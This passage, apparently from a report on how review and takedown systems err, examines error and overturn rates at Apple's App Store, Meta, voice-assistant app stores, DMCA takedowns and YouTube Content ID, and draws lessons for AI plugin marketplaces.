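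Some insurers had applied their own requirements that were not in those rules, such as an x-ray before more advanced imaging. An internal auditor using the insurer's criteria would probably have approved the resulting denials, which is a strong reason to use outside auditors. Appeals suggest a much higher error rate. Henry reports in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 95% of denials in certain settings. The settings and years differ from those of the audit, so the figures don't conflict, but 95% would be a badly wrong estimate of the general error rate.

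Among online platforms, Meta publishes an error estimate based on samples. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label samples of content the company has acted on and estimate how much of it broke a rule. Two people may review an item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta acknowledges that its labelers sometimes make mistakes and that the measure does not yet cover all enforcement.

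In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that about one in ten of its removals was wrong, which amounted to fewer than one in 1,000 of all the posts people produced. The first figure helps a developer judge how far to trust a removal, and the second how likely a harmless post is to be removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that precision had reached around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026, but gives no range or sample size for these averages.

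Appeals Centre Europe, by comparison, disagreed with 55% of the Facebook removals and 47% of the Instagram removals it reviewed, in a period that partly overlaps. Selection probably explains most of the gap, since users chose which removals to dispute. Some may also arise because Meta's own staff label its samples, and an outside audit of the same samples would show how much.

Nothing comparable seems to exist for ChatGPT's plugin directory, Claude's connector directory or ClawHub. Apple, which has reviewed apps for much longer, has not published a false-positive rate either, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report*. The audit in the examples above (400 removals and 1,000 approvals) would take 2,800 reviews if two people judged each listing.

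## What app store review records show

Apple opened its App Store to outside developers in 2008 and has published yearly counts of its review decisions since 2023. It agreed to publish them when it settled a class action by developers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data*. AI marketplaces are adopting much the same procedure as Apple, with checks before publication, removals afterward and appeals to the company itself. Apple's counts show the results of that procedure on a large scale, though they leave some questions open.

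### Two years of Apple's figures

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 7,771,599 | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 1,931,400 (25%) | 2,093,244 (23%) |
| Submissions approved after rejection | 295,109 | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Removed for fraud | 38,315 | 90,608 |
| Removed under the design guideline | 42,252 | 72,271 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,224 | 26,305 |
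| Apps restored after appeal | 421 | 423 |

The 2025 column comes from Apple. For 2024, the submission and rejection figures come from 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*, the restoration figures from AppleInsider, and the rest from MacRumors.

Most rejections have little to do with safety. In 2025 Apple cited its performance rules, which cover areas such as completeness and accurate descriptions, about 1.35 million times, and its safety rules 151,159 times. These are counts of citations rather than apps, because one rejection can cite several rules and a developer may submit the same app many times.

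Removals doubled between the two years, yet appeals and restorations hardly changed. Nearly all of the increase came from removals for fraud or under the design guideline. Apple says the design removals in 2025 came from a continuing clean-up of outdated apps. Developers who abandoned an app years ago have little reason to appeal, and fraudsters may prefer to start again under another name, so the extra removals would add few appeals. The fall in the appeal rate from 32% to 16% is therefore poor evidence that developers had become happier with Apple's decisions.

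### Why so few removed apps come back

Apple restored 1.6% of the apps whose removal developers appealed in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Like any overturn rate, this isn't an error rate. Fraud and the clean-up made up about 98% of removals in both years, so the figure mostly reflects how Apple handles those two groups and gives little idea of how it handles an ordinary developer's dispute over, say, a copycat rule.

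Apple's explanation that most appealed removals involved fraud or illegality is plausible, but it relies on the findings that developers dispute in their appeals. If Apple wrongly suspects a developer of fraud and rejects the appeal on the same evidence, the case still appears in the statistics as a failed appeal in a fraud case.

IBTimes UK cites a claim by a former head of App Store review that Apple increasingly blocks legitimate developers because it wrongly suspects them of fraud. The outlet could not verify the claim, but Apple's figures for developer accounts give it a little support. Apple terminated 193,035 accounts in 2025, all but 333 of them for fraud, and restored 499 after 10,127 appeals. At least 166 of the restored accounts must therefore have been terminated for fraud, unless some were terminated in earlier years. Apple restored 225 accounts in 2024. The increase could be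 due to more mistakes, more lenient reviewers or the rise of about a third in terminations.

Apple doesn't publish appeals or restorations by the reason for removal, so a developer accused of copying a rival can't tell how often Apple reverses such removals. In 2025, Apple removed about 4,000 apps for reasons other than fraud and the design clean-up. If all 423 restorations came from that group, Apple reversed more than one in ten of those removals. If the restorations were spread evenly over all removals, the rate would be one in 400.

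Restoration rates also vary by country, from 0.7% in Türkiye to 3.3% in Canada, with the United States at 2.2%. Different mixes of removals or unequal treatment could explain the variation.

### What approval after a rejection means

The 387,087 submissions that Apple approved after rejection in 2025 could include far more corrected review errors than the 423 restorations, or almost none, because Apple's label indicates only that approval followed rejection. MacRumors describes the equivalent 2024 figure as submissions approved after the developer had addressed the issue.

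Many of these developers presumably did fix something. AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display* summarizes documents from the 2021 trial between Apple and Epic Games. Reviewers needed more information in 14% of cases, and about 10% involved bugs. If an app crashes and the developer repairs it, both the rejection and the later approval are correct. The reviewer also hasn't made a mistake if the developer only had to send a password, though the app itself may never have had a fault.

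Formal appeals can explain only a small share of the approvals after rejection. Warwick reports in *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers* that Apple executive Trystan Kosmynka testified in court that developers appealed fewer than 1% of rejections and that Apple upheld most of the appealed rejections. If that still held in 2025, developers filed at most 21,000 appeals and won fewer than half of them. Successful appeals would then account for less than 3% of the approvals after rejection.

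Developers can also correct a reviewer's mistake without filing an appeal. They can reply to a rejection through App Store Connect, Apple's website for developers, and attach screenshots or documents. A reviewer who has misread a feature may accept the explanation and approve the app, but Apple doesn't publish how often this happens. If one in ten approvals that followed a rejection happened this way, there would have been nearly 39,000 mistaken rejections in a year, about 90 times the number of apps restored after removal.

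Apple could narrow this down by checking whether the approved version was identical to the rejected one. An AI marketplace could do the same by comparing fingerprints, which a system like ClawHub's already computes for each skill. If an identical version passes without new information, that suggests one of the two reviewers was wrong, though it could be the second one.

### Complaints in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires Apple to publish separate figures for its European stores. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) covers January to June 2025, when the company received 1,337 complaints. It upheld its original decision in 824 cases and reversed it in 179, while 334 were still pending. The reversal rate among decided complaints was 18%, about 11 times the worldwide rate for removed apps.

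The difference probably has more to do with what people complained about than with European law. The EU total includes disputes over apps, but also over deleted customer reviews, advertisements and reports of illegal content. In those six months, Apple removed 8.7 million ratings and reviews in the EU but only 48,205 apps.

PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* describes Apple's report for the first half of 2026. Of 828 complaints about removed or less visible content, 236 led to a full reversal and 32 to a partial one, for a combined rate of 32%. Of 370 complaints about suspended or terminated accounts, only eight succeeded, after a median of three weeks. The 32% isn't a reliable estimate of a developer's chance of getting an app back, because many of the successful complaints may have been about customer reviews.

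EU rules also require error rates for automated tools, but Apple gives none. In the 2025 report, Apple argues that error rates "do not apply" because its software only flags customer reviews for human moderators. According to PPC Land, Apple repeated this argument in 2026 in every accuracy field on the form.

The argument is weak even where people make every decision. Moderators see what the software flags, so if it misses a kind of scam, they don't see it. A moderator with little time may also accept a wrong flag. Apple's claim about customer reviews is undercut by its footnotes, where it says that some of the 7.1 million measures detected solely by automated means were ratings and reviews that software also removed on its own. For apps, Apple says that a specialist always decides, but it could still publish how often specialists agree with the software or with each other.

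### Reversals that come with reasons

A much smaller set of EU complaints is more informative because Apple explains why it reversed its decisions. A separate regulation on how platforms treat business users, often called P2B, requires platforms to report on complaints each year. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints for the year to July 12, 2025. Apple upheld 43 of its decisions and reversed five.

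Three of those five reversals came after developers sent information to address a violation, so they aren't evidence that Apple was wrong at the start. In the other two cases, Apple had flagged developer accounts for termination, then investigated and found evidence for keeping the accounts open. It withdrew the flags and put the developers' apps back in the store. These two come closest to documented wrongful removals. Apple doesn't name the developers or say what they had supposedly done or how long their apps were missing.

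The same document goes back to 2020, and over five years Apple reversed 22 decisions out of 211 complaints. The explanations fall into these groups:

| Apple's reason for the reversal | Cases |
|---|---|
| The developer addressed the violation, promised improvements or settled a dispute | 15 |
| An investigation found evidence in the developer's favor | 5 |
| The developer supplied clarifying or supporting information | 2 |

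The overturn rate is about 10%, but only the last two groups, about 3% of complaints, look like corrections of a mistake. The sample is tiny, and developers who use this procedure are unlikely to be typical. Still, the gap shows that an overturn rate can be well above the rate of admitted errors. If other marketplaces' reversals have a similar mix, most of them give developers a second chance rather than correct a mistake.

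Apple answered these complaints in about four days on average, compared with a median of 15 days under the general EU procedure.

### Forty minutes without Telegram

On the evening of August 3, 2026, Apple removed the messaging app Telegram from the App Store. The app was back about 40 minutes later, according to MacRumors' *Telegram Briefly Removed From App Store* (2026), and people who already had it could use it throughout. In a statement reproduced in iPhone in Canada's *Apple Briefly Pulls Telegram From App Store Over Content Violation* (2026), Apple said its review had found content that broke its rules on child sexual abuse material. Apple restored the app after Telegram deleted the content and banned the user who posted it.

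PPC Land's *Apple briefly drops Telegram from App Store after planted illegal content* summarizes a different account from Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, who said that a user planted the material in a public chat and that Apple acted without contacting Telegram first. Durov presented this as a warning to other developers whose apps carry users' posts.

The two accounts are compatible, and they don't settle whether Apple made a mistake. If the rule forbids such material from ever appearing in an app, the removal was correct. If it requires developers to delete the material promptly, Apple enforced it before Telegram had a chance to comply. Under the first reading, anyone could get a rival's app removed by posting such material in it. Under the second, the app stays in the store while its developer responds, which is hard to defend for material this serious unless the developer responds very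 fast.

The same ambiguity could affect a plugin that searches public posts or shared documents. Even if the developer wrote the code correctly, the plugin may return something illegal that a stranger recently uploaded.

### Removals that governments demand

Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because governments demanded it, each only in the country concerned. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026) reports that Russia accounted for 1,213 of these removals, up from 171 in 2024 and seven in 2022. Apple doesn't name the apps, but the Russian investigative outlet iStories believes that most were VPNs, which people use to get around internet blocks.

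In China, by contrast, removals fell from 1,307 in 2024 to 196 in 2025. AppleInsider reports that 1,131 of the 2024 removals were games without the license that Chinese law requires. Others were more obviously political. AAP FactCheck's *Telegram app hoax reposted after CEO's arrest* notes that Apple removed WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Threads from its Chinese store in April 2024 at the government's request.

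The United States accounts for 39 removals in 2025, all of them apps from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. A law on apps controlled by foreign adversaries prevented Apple from distributing them. Apple restored them on February 13, 2025, after an executive order rather than an appeal on the merits.

Meduza reports that Google received 801 removal demands from Russia's internet regulator in 2025. There is no comparable figure for removals from Google's store, so we can't tell whether Google complied more or less often than Apple.

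These removals don't fit well into the four outcomes described earlier. Apple requires apps to follow local law, so removing an illegal VPN is correct under its rules, even though the VPN may be safe and work as promised. If a marketplace counts such removals as violations found, it will seem better at catching bad software whenever a government becomes stricter. It should count them separately and name the government and the law, as Apple does in a supplementary file.

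### What the Epic trial showed about reviewers

Epic sued Apple over its control of the App Store, and the trial revealed details that Apple's yearly figures omit. According to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021), about 500 reviewers handled 100,000 submissions a week, or about 200 each. If they spent a 40-hour week only on reviews, they had about 12 minutes per submission. Warwick reports that Kosmynka testified the last review he did took five minutes.

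Five minutes may be enough to review a small update, and AppleInsider notes that updates made up 60% of reviews. It is too short to explore a large new app or discover a feature that appears only after a week of use. But App Review is only one of several layers of protection against malware, as the court described it in the *Epic v. Apple order* (2021). Another is sandboxing, in which the phone's operating system stops an app from doing things the user hasn't authorized.

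The court still criticized the review process. It noted developers' complaints that the guidelines were unclear and that Apple applied them inconsistently, and it attributed part of the problem to the number of submissions and the small staff. It also found that Apple had been slow to hire more reviewers and to use automated tools, which Google adopted earlier.

Apple has since expanded both its review staff and its use of automation. Its EU report for early 2026 counts 687 moderators, according to PPC Land, and MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* describes how Apple now uses AI to flag suspicious patterns for reviewers. But submissions have also grown, to about 175,000 a week. If the 687 include everyone who reviews new submissions, which isn't certain, each has an average of less than ten minutes per submission.

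Apple also rejected a smaller share of submissions in 2025 (23%) than it did between 2017 and 2019 (33% to 36%). This may be because developers have learned what reviewers want, more submissions are routine updates, or reviewers are less strict. The rejection rate alone doesn't show which of these reasons apply.

"We do make mistakes," Kosmynka said of rejections, adding that the number was a small fraction. He inferred this from how rarely developers appeal, whereas an audit would have to check the decisions directly. Nothing in his reported testimony suggests that Apple had checked a random sample.

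The trial also examined whether Apple used app review against competitors. Philip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, believed that it did and cited the rejection of Google Voice, a calling app, on what he considered a pretext. The court found little objective evidence that Apple used review this way. Shoemaker had himself acknowledged that Google Voice was among the first apps of its kind and that Apple hadn't known how to respond. Reviewers can thus make a bad decision about a new type of product without anyone intending to protect Apple's business. Similar mistakes are a risk for plugins, most of which are new types of product.

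### What Apple's review misses

Epic's lawyers also criticized Apple's review for approving apps it should have rejected. Courthouse News reported that they presented internal emails in which Apple managers dealt with violent and sexual apps that had passed review. Kosmynka replied, "We certainly miss some but it's a small fraction." Apple approved roughly three million submissions in 2019, so even one miss in a thousand would have meant about 3,000 bad approvals that year.

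Apple learned of some misses only because outsiders complained. Warwick writes that Apple staff used to call such reports "under the bus" because a rival or a journalist had thrown an app under the bus by pointing out its violation. Apple later chose a more neutral name.

The 90,608 fraud removals in 2025 also suggest that review misses some fraudulent apps, since all of those apps had been available in the store. Not all of them were reviewers' errors, because some developers change an app after approval, and when Apple terminates an account it also removes the developer's other apps, including any that are harmless.

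According to PPC Land, Apple's EU report for the first half of 2026 shows that people had downloaded the apps Apple removed in that period almost 260 million times. This figure also combines serious fraud with outdated apps, so it doesn't show how many people were harmed. It is still more useful than a count of removed apps because it reflects exposure, and one popular scam can do more damage than many that nobody installs.

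### An experiment with forbidden voice apps

Removals cover only the violations that Apple eventually found. Researchers can learn how many violations a review process lets through by submitting products that they know break the rules and checking which ones are approved. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) tested the voice assistants Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant this way.

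Outside developers could extend Alexa and Google Assistant with voice apps, which Amazon calls skills and Google called actions. These ran on servers the developer controlled, as MCP servers do now. Reviewers could talk to a voice app but couldn't inspect the program behind it, and the developer could change that program after approval without another review.

Between April 2019 and July 2020, Cheng and colleagues submitted 234 voice apps to Amazon and 381 to Google. Each broke one of 55 rules. Some contained advertising or hateful remarks, and others asked children for personal details without a proper privacy policy. Five security researchers confirmed that each app violated a rule. The team kept the apps simple and at first put most violations where a reviewer would encounter them immediately. Once an app was approved, the team deleted the offending content and any data collected.

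| | Submitted | Eventually approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

The 100% for Amazon is a little misleading because it includes repeated attempts. Amazon approved 193 of the 234 apps, or 82%, on the first attempt. It rejected the other 41, mostly over privacy policies, and approved them only after the researchers revised them to make the violations harder to find. The first-attempt figure is the better estimate of how often a reviewer missed a plain violation. Google's figures also include repeated attempts, so its reviewers probably missed fewer violations on the first attempt than the table suggests.

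These are the shares of bad submissions that passed, and they don't measure how many of the voice apps in either store were bad. They also weight all 55 rules equally, though Cheng and colleagues considered 29 of them high-risk, so some of the misses would have done little harm. Still, Google's stricter treatment of children's apps suggests that a company can catch many more violations when it tries.

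The researchers also saw how Amazon's reviewers missed violations. Reviewers usually heard fewer than three responses from an app, and they seemed to rely heavily on a form in which developers declared whether their app collected personal information. One children's app asked for the child's full name, and the reviewers entered full names themselves and then approved it. Amazon once took a day to approve 20 apps that a single account had submitted within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule.

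Reviewers were also inconsistent. Amazon first rejected an app called Surprising Art Facts because no app may contain hateful material. On the second attempt, it rejected the same content because children's apps may not contain it. On the third, it approved the app. Google also rejected an action and then approved an identical one.

This inconsistency helps dishonest developers who resubmit the same product. Suppose reviewers catch a violation nine times out of ten, and each review is independent of the last. A developer who submits the same product five times then has about a 41% chance of getting it approved. Marketplaces that invite developers to fix and resubmit should therefore show each reviewer the earlier rejections. Some of the apps Apple approved after first rejecting them could also contain violations that the second reviewer missed.

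### What has changed since that experiment

Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added further checks, and Google promised to keep improving its own. Google has since decided to end these conversational actions. The 2020 pass rates therefore predate the changes Amazon reported and cover a Google system that no longer exists in that form.

Young, Liao and colleagues, in *SkillDetective* (2022), later used an automated tool to converse with 54,055 Alexa apps and 5,583 Google apps in the stores. It identified violations in 11% of the Alexa apps and 3% of the Google apps. The gap is consistent with the earlier finding that Google's review was stricter, although automated tools also make mistakes, and many of the apps had probably passed review before Amazon added its checks.

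Amazon's review also frustrated developers who were trying to comply. Seymour, Abdi and colleagues (2024), in *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, analyzed interviews with 27 of them. Ordinary apps usually passed without trouble, but unusual ones received contradictory decisions. One developer described a rejection over a feature that had passed review about 20 times in two years. Another said the French team objected to something no other country's team had noticed, while the Mexican team objected to something else. A third worried that a reviewer might test their booking app when nothing was available and conclude that it didn't work.

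Several professional developers said that contacts inside Amazon, which hobbyists rarely had, could speed up a decision. One recalled that Amazon held up an app, added a rule against one of the app's features and then rejected it. About six weeks later, by that developer's account, an Amazon-owned company released an app with the same feature. As with Shoemaker's claims about Apple, this is one side's account. The interviews can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are.

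Unpredictable review also appears to harm users. Changes to an Alexa app's spoken commands required a new review, but changes on the developer's own server did not. Developers tired of arguing with reviewers therefore made as many changes as they could on the server. These were ordinary developers making routine updates, but Amazon's reviewers never saw the changes.

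## What research on copyright takedowns shows

Outsiders who study review at Apple or OpenAI have little data beyond totals. Copyright takedowns are easier to examine because Google shares the requests it receives with Lumen, a public archive where researchers can read them individually. Each takedown also starts with a complaint from someone who wants the material removed. Copyright is therefore a good field for studying wrongful removals, but a less reliable guide to cases flagged by a marketplace's own scanner.

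### From notice to restoration

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. Section 512 of the act gives online platforms a "safe harbor", which means that they don't owe damages for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions. For a platform that hosts users' material, the main condition is to follow this procedure:

1. A copyright owner sends the platform a notice that identifies the work and the material that supposedly infringes it, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized.
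2. The platform promptly removes the material and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The user must give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the copyright owner and waits between 10 and 14 business days.
5. If the owner hasn't sued by then, the platform restores the material.

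The platform never has to decide who is right. That makes the procedure cheap to run, but the material stays offline for at least two weeks, even if the notice was plainly wrong and the user replied within the hour. Search engines also remove links on request, but only hosts have a duty to restore material, and the owner of a delisted website may never hear about the request.

The two sides also take different risks. The user swears that the removal was a mistake, while the sender of a notice swears only that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) recommended that Congress drop the waiting period and that senders also swear that their claim is accurate.

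Users can sue over a false notice, but only if the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts. A recent case shows how hard this is to prove. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted clips of city government meetings on YouTube. In September 2023 the local public access station, which had recorded the meetings, sent three notices about 15 of the clips. YouTube removed the clips and temporarily disabled the channel under its three-strikes policy, days before a local election. The journalists sued, arguing that the station had not properly considered fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying for purposes such as news reporting.

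The journalists lost. According to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026), the court held that a sender's subjective belief in the infringement is enough, even if the belief is unreasonable and self-serving. Gedlu writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents the journalists and plans to appeal. *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the clips consisted entirely of the station's footage apart from titles and captions, so the station's belief may not have been absurd. But under this ruling, a sender who never thinks hard about fair use is safer than one who does and has doubts.

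### Why a cautious platform removes too much

Suppose a platform receives a notice and thinks the material infringes copyright with probability p. Keeping infringing material costs the platform L, mainly in legal risk, and removing lawful material costs it C, mainly in annoyed users. Removal is the cheaper choice whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (L + C).

If leaving up infringing material costs a platform $990 and removing lawful material costs it $10, the platform should remove anything with more than a 1% chance of infringing. Most of what it removes near that threshold will be lawful, even if its staff make no mistakes and act in its interests. Checking each notice more carefully would reduce the number of lawful items removed, but the platform would pay for the checks and get little of the benefit.

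*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) describes a 2004 test by Nas that used a website containing an 1871 work by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch authors. The site stated that the work was in the public domain. Nas sent complaints on behalf of an invented copyright owner to ten Dutch providers, and seven of them removed or blocked the site. The paper also cites a study by Erickson and Kretschmer, which found that rightsholders' requests affected how often parodies were taken down, but a change in the law on parody did not.

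The formula also implies that platforms will resist removal requests if wrongful removals harm them enough. Fiala and Husovec suggest the "right to be forgotten" as an example. European law sometimes requires search engines to hide inaccurate or outdated results about a person, and Google disputes many of these requests, including in court. Missing results make a search engine worse, so Google has a business reason to be careful.

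In the United States, L may have fallen. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider isn't liable merely because it knows that customers will use its service to infringe. The court also confirmed that failing to meet the safe-harbor conditions doesn't in itself make a company liable, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026). In theory, platforms could now risk rejecting more of the doubtful notices they receive.

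Lawyers don't expect a sudden change. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most companies will keep following the DMCA for the extra protection. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, doesn't think the ruling is "a get-out-of-jail-free card" for ignoring notices. Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* reports that a Ukrainian hosting company that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" services cited the ruling to challenge a $42 million judgment, but a federal judge refused to throw it out. The research described below predates *Cox* or covers earlier data, so platforms may since have become somewhat less eager to remove material.

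### Reading the requests sent to Google

In the first of three studies, Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online platforms and senders of takedown notices. Most of the platforms still received few notices and had people check them. A smaller group, which the researchers call "DMCA Auto", received so many machine-generated notices that it had automated its responses. Some platforms went beyond what the law requires, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly.

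For the second study, the researchers and a team of law graduates read a random sample of about 1,800 takedown requests. The sample came from more than 108 million requests that the Lumen archive received over six months, most of them about links in Google's web search. Every request in the sample seemed to come from an automated system. The team coded the problems it could see:

| Problem | Share of requests |
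|---|---|
| The material did not match the work named in the request | 4% (1 in 25) |
| The request may not have identified the work or the material well enough | 15% |
| The use might have been fair use | 7% (1 in 14) |
| Questionable overall | 28.4% |

Some requests concerned websites that had already shut down, and others involved complaints that weren't about copyright. One request can have several problems, so the rows may overlap.

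Mismatches are the clearest errors. In a typical one, the request would name a film but link to a page about something else with a similar title. Urban and colleagues estimate that 4.5 million of the 108 million requests were mismatches. Treating the sample as 1,800 independent draws gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.6 to 5.6 million, so the estimate is fairly precise despite the small sample.

The third study covered takedown requests about Google's image search, most of them from individuals and small businesses rather than automated systems. Of these requests, 70% raised serious questions. But one person had sent 53% of all the requests, and the researchers judged all of that person's requests likely to be invalid. Among the rest, 36.8% were questionable, according to Fiala and Husovec. Nearly one in six of these remaining requests seemed to concern something copyright doesn't cover, and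 one in nine raised a question of fair use.

One determined sender almost doubled the system's apparent error rate. Anyone reporting an error rate for a marketplace should first check whether a few senders account for most of the complaints.

Neither sample contained counter-notices. In the interviews, platforms generally described the procedure as impractical and rarely used. This is less surprising for search, where many site owners wouldn't have known about the request and had no right to have their links restored. But hosts receive few counter-notices too. Fiala and Husovec cite company reports in which counter-notices often amount to less than 1% of removals, far below any estimate of the share of bad notices.

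### What "questionable" leaves open

The 28% figure counts questionable takedown requests, some of which may be valid. A request may describe a pirated film badly but still concern a real infringement. A possible fair use may turn out not to be one, since even courts disagree about such cases. Some mistaken requests also do little harm, such as those asking Google to delist a page on a website that no longer exists.

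The true share of wrong requests could also be higher than 28%. The researchers could compare a request with the material it targeted, but they often couldn't know whether the sender owned the work or had already licensed the use. They would not have flagged a false ownership claim if every field was filled in correctly. The figure is best understood as the share of requests that a careful reviewer should have stopped to check.

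The sample invites several objections, which Urban and colleagues partly answer in the report:

- Nearly all the data comes from Google, whose search engine is unlike a site that hosts people's videos. The researchers reply that Google was the only company to have published such records over a long period. Their own interviews also show that most platforms work differently, which is a good reason not to apply the 28% to them.
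- Google helped to pay for the research, and a finding that notices are unreliable suits Google. The researchers disclose this and state that neither Google nor their other funder directed the work or saw the results before publication.
- The category of questionable requests combines technical faults with serious ones. The report gives separate figures for the main problems, so readers can use the 4% if they want only clear errors. For badly identified works, the researchers say that they applied a conservative measure.
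- One person dominates the image-search sample. The report analyzes the other requests separately, though the 70% in its summary includes that person's.

Those answers address the funding and the single sender better than the reliance on Google, which no analysis of the same archive could fix.

Fiala and Husovec report that an earlier study by Urban and Quilter, from 2006, found significant problems in 31% of notices. The similarity to 28% doesn't show that quality stayed the same for a decade, because large copyright owners had since switched to automated systems that send notices by the million, and the definitions may differ. Fiala and Husovec also cite work by Seng, who found faults in 8.3% of notices but counted only failures to meet the formal requirements.

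A bad notice does harm only if the platform acts on it. In the image-search study, Google removed 58.8% of the links, and 70.3% of requests were questionable. If both figures cover the same requests, at least 29% of all requests were both questionable and successful, which is nearly half of what Google removed in the sample.

The volume has grown greatly since then. Google's search engine received more than five billion requests in 2025, about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Google removed about 54% of the links. Another 35% weren't in its index yet, so it blocked them from appearing in future results. It had already received 8% in earlier requests, and it took no action on only 3%. TorrentFreak writes that Google is typically good at spotting requests against innocent pages, such as Wikipedia articles or government websites, if the site has a certain audience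 and reputation. Obscure sites are presumably less well protected, and new developers in a plugin directory would face a similar risk.

### YouTube's 2.5 billion claims

YouTube handles nearly all of its copyright enforcement through a private system called Content ID. Film studios, record labels and other large copyright owners supply copies of their works, and Content ID compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video and then blocks the video, collects its advertising revenue for the owner, or just tracks its viewers, depending on what the owner chose in advance. Owners choose the revenue for over 90% of claims, so most claims leave the video up.

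TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* summarizes YouTube's latest figures:

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won after losing a dispute | 75% |
| Claims that reached the point where the owner had to sue | 10,698 |

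Fewer than 1% of the claims in the last row led to a lawsuit, or at most 106 in the whole year.

An uploader's dispute goes first to the claimant, not YouTube, and the claimant has 30 days to respond. If the claimant doesn't respond, the claim expires, and if the claimant upholds it, it counts as resolved in the claimant's favor, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. The uploader can appeal an upheld claim, and the claimant then has seven days to withdraw it or file a formal DMCA notice. If that notice succeeds, the video comes down and the channel gets a copyright strike. An uploader who keeps contesting a claim that was costing only a little advertising money may therefore put the whole channel at risk.

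A low dispute rate and a high success rate might look contradictory. If two-thirds of disputed claims are wrong, how can so few people object? The two figures describe different groups, and they are compatible with very different amounts of error. Take 100,000 claims and suppose, for simplicity, that every dispute ends correctly:

| | If 2% of claims are wrong | If 20% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|
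| Wrong claims | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong claims disputed | 346 (17%) | 346 (1.7%) |
| Correct claims disputed | 167 (0.17%) | 167 (0.21%) |
| Dispute rate | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67% | 67% |

The two cases differ only in how willing wrongly accused uploaders are to object, and YouTube would publish the same two percentages in both.

Many uploaders have little reason to dispute a claim because they weren't earning the revenue that the claimant collects. Others don't understand the claim or fear a strike. Those who do object are probably the most confident, which raises the success rate of disputes.

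Uploaders' success rate is also higher because some claimants never respond to disputes. An owner with millions of claims may not find it worthwhile to defend one on a video with 300 views. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a small study by Berkowitz of 29 disputed claims. The owners explicitly released eight, and the other 21 expired, though some of those may have been correct. If this split is typical, uploaders win mostly by default, as in the cases that raised the overturn rate at Appeals Centre Europe.

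In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13% of the copyright claims that people made by hand and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. These rates don't show whether people make more mistakes than the matching software or handle harder cases.

Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID more directly, using a method similar to the experiment with forbidden voice apps. They uploaded music whose copyright status they knew and recorded how the system responded. According to a preliminary draft from July 2026, it flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone. The system was generally good at recognizing music, and its mistakes often came from incomplete or unverified ownership records. For example, YouTube doesn't ask owners when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the work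 enters the public domain, until someone disputes it.

The researchers report that Content ID also missed many works, flagging about 90% of those represented by the major labels but only about 50% of others.

The false-positive rate of nearly half comes from test uploads that the researchers chose to probe the system. Ordinary uploads contain a different mix of music, so the rate can't be applied to YouTube's 2.5 billion claims. Still, it suggests that a dispute rate of 0.51% is no evidence of accuracy.

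### Notices sent in bad faith

Most wrong notices are probably careless rather than malicious. For example, a news channel gave Content ID some public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system then made claims against other channels with the same footage, including NASA's own. YouTube describes four common types of people who send wrong notices deliberately: impersonators, competitors, people who backdate a work to make it look older than the original, and "reputation managers" who want to hide criticism.

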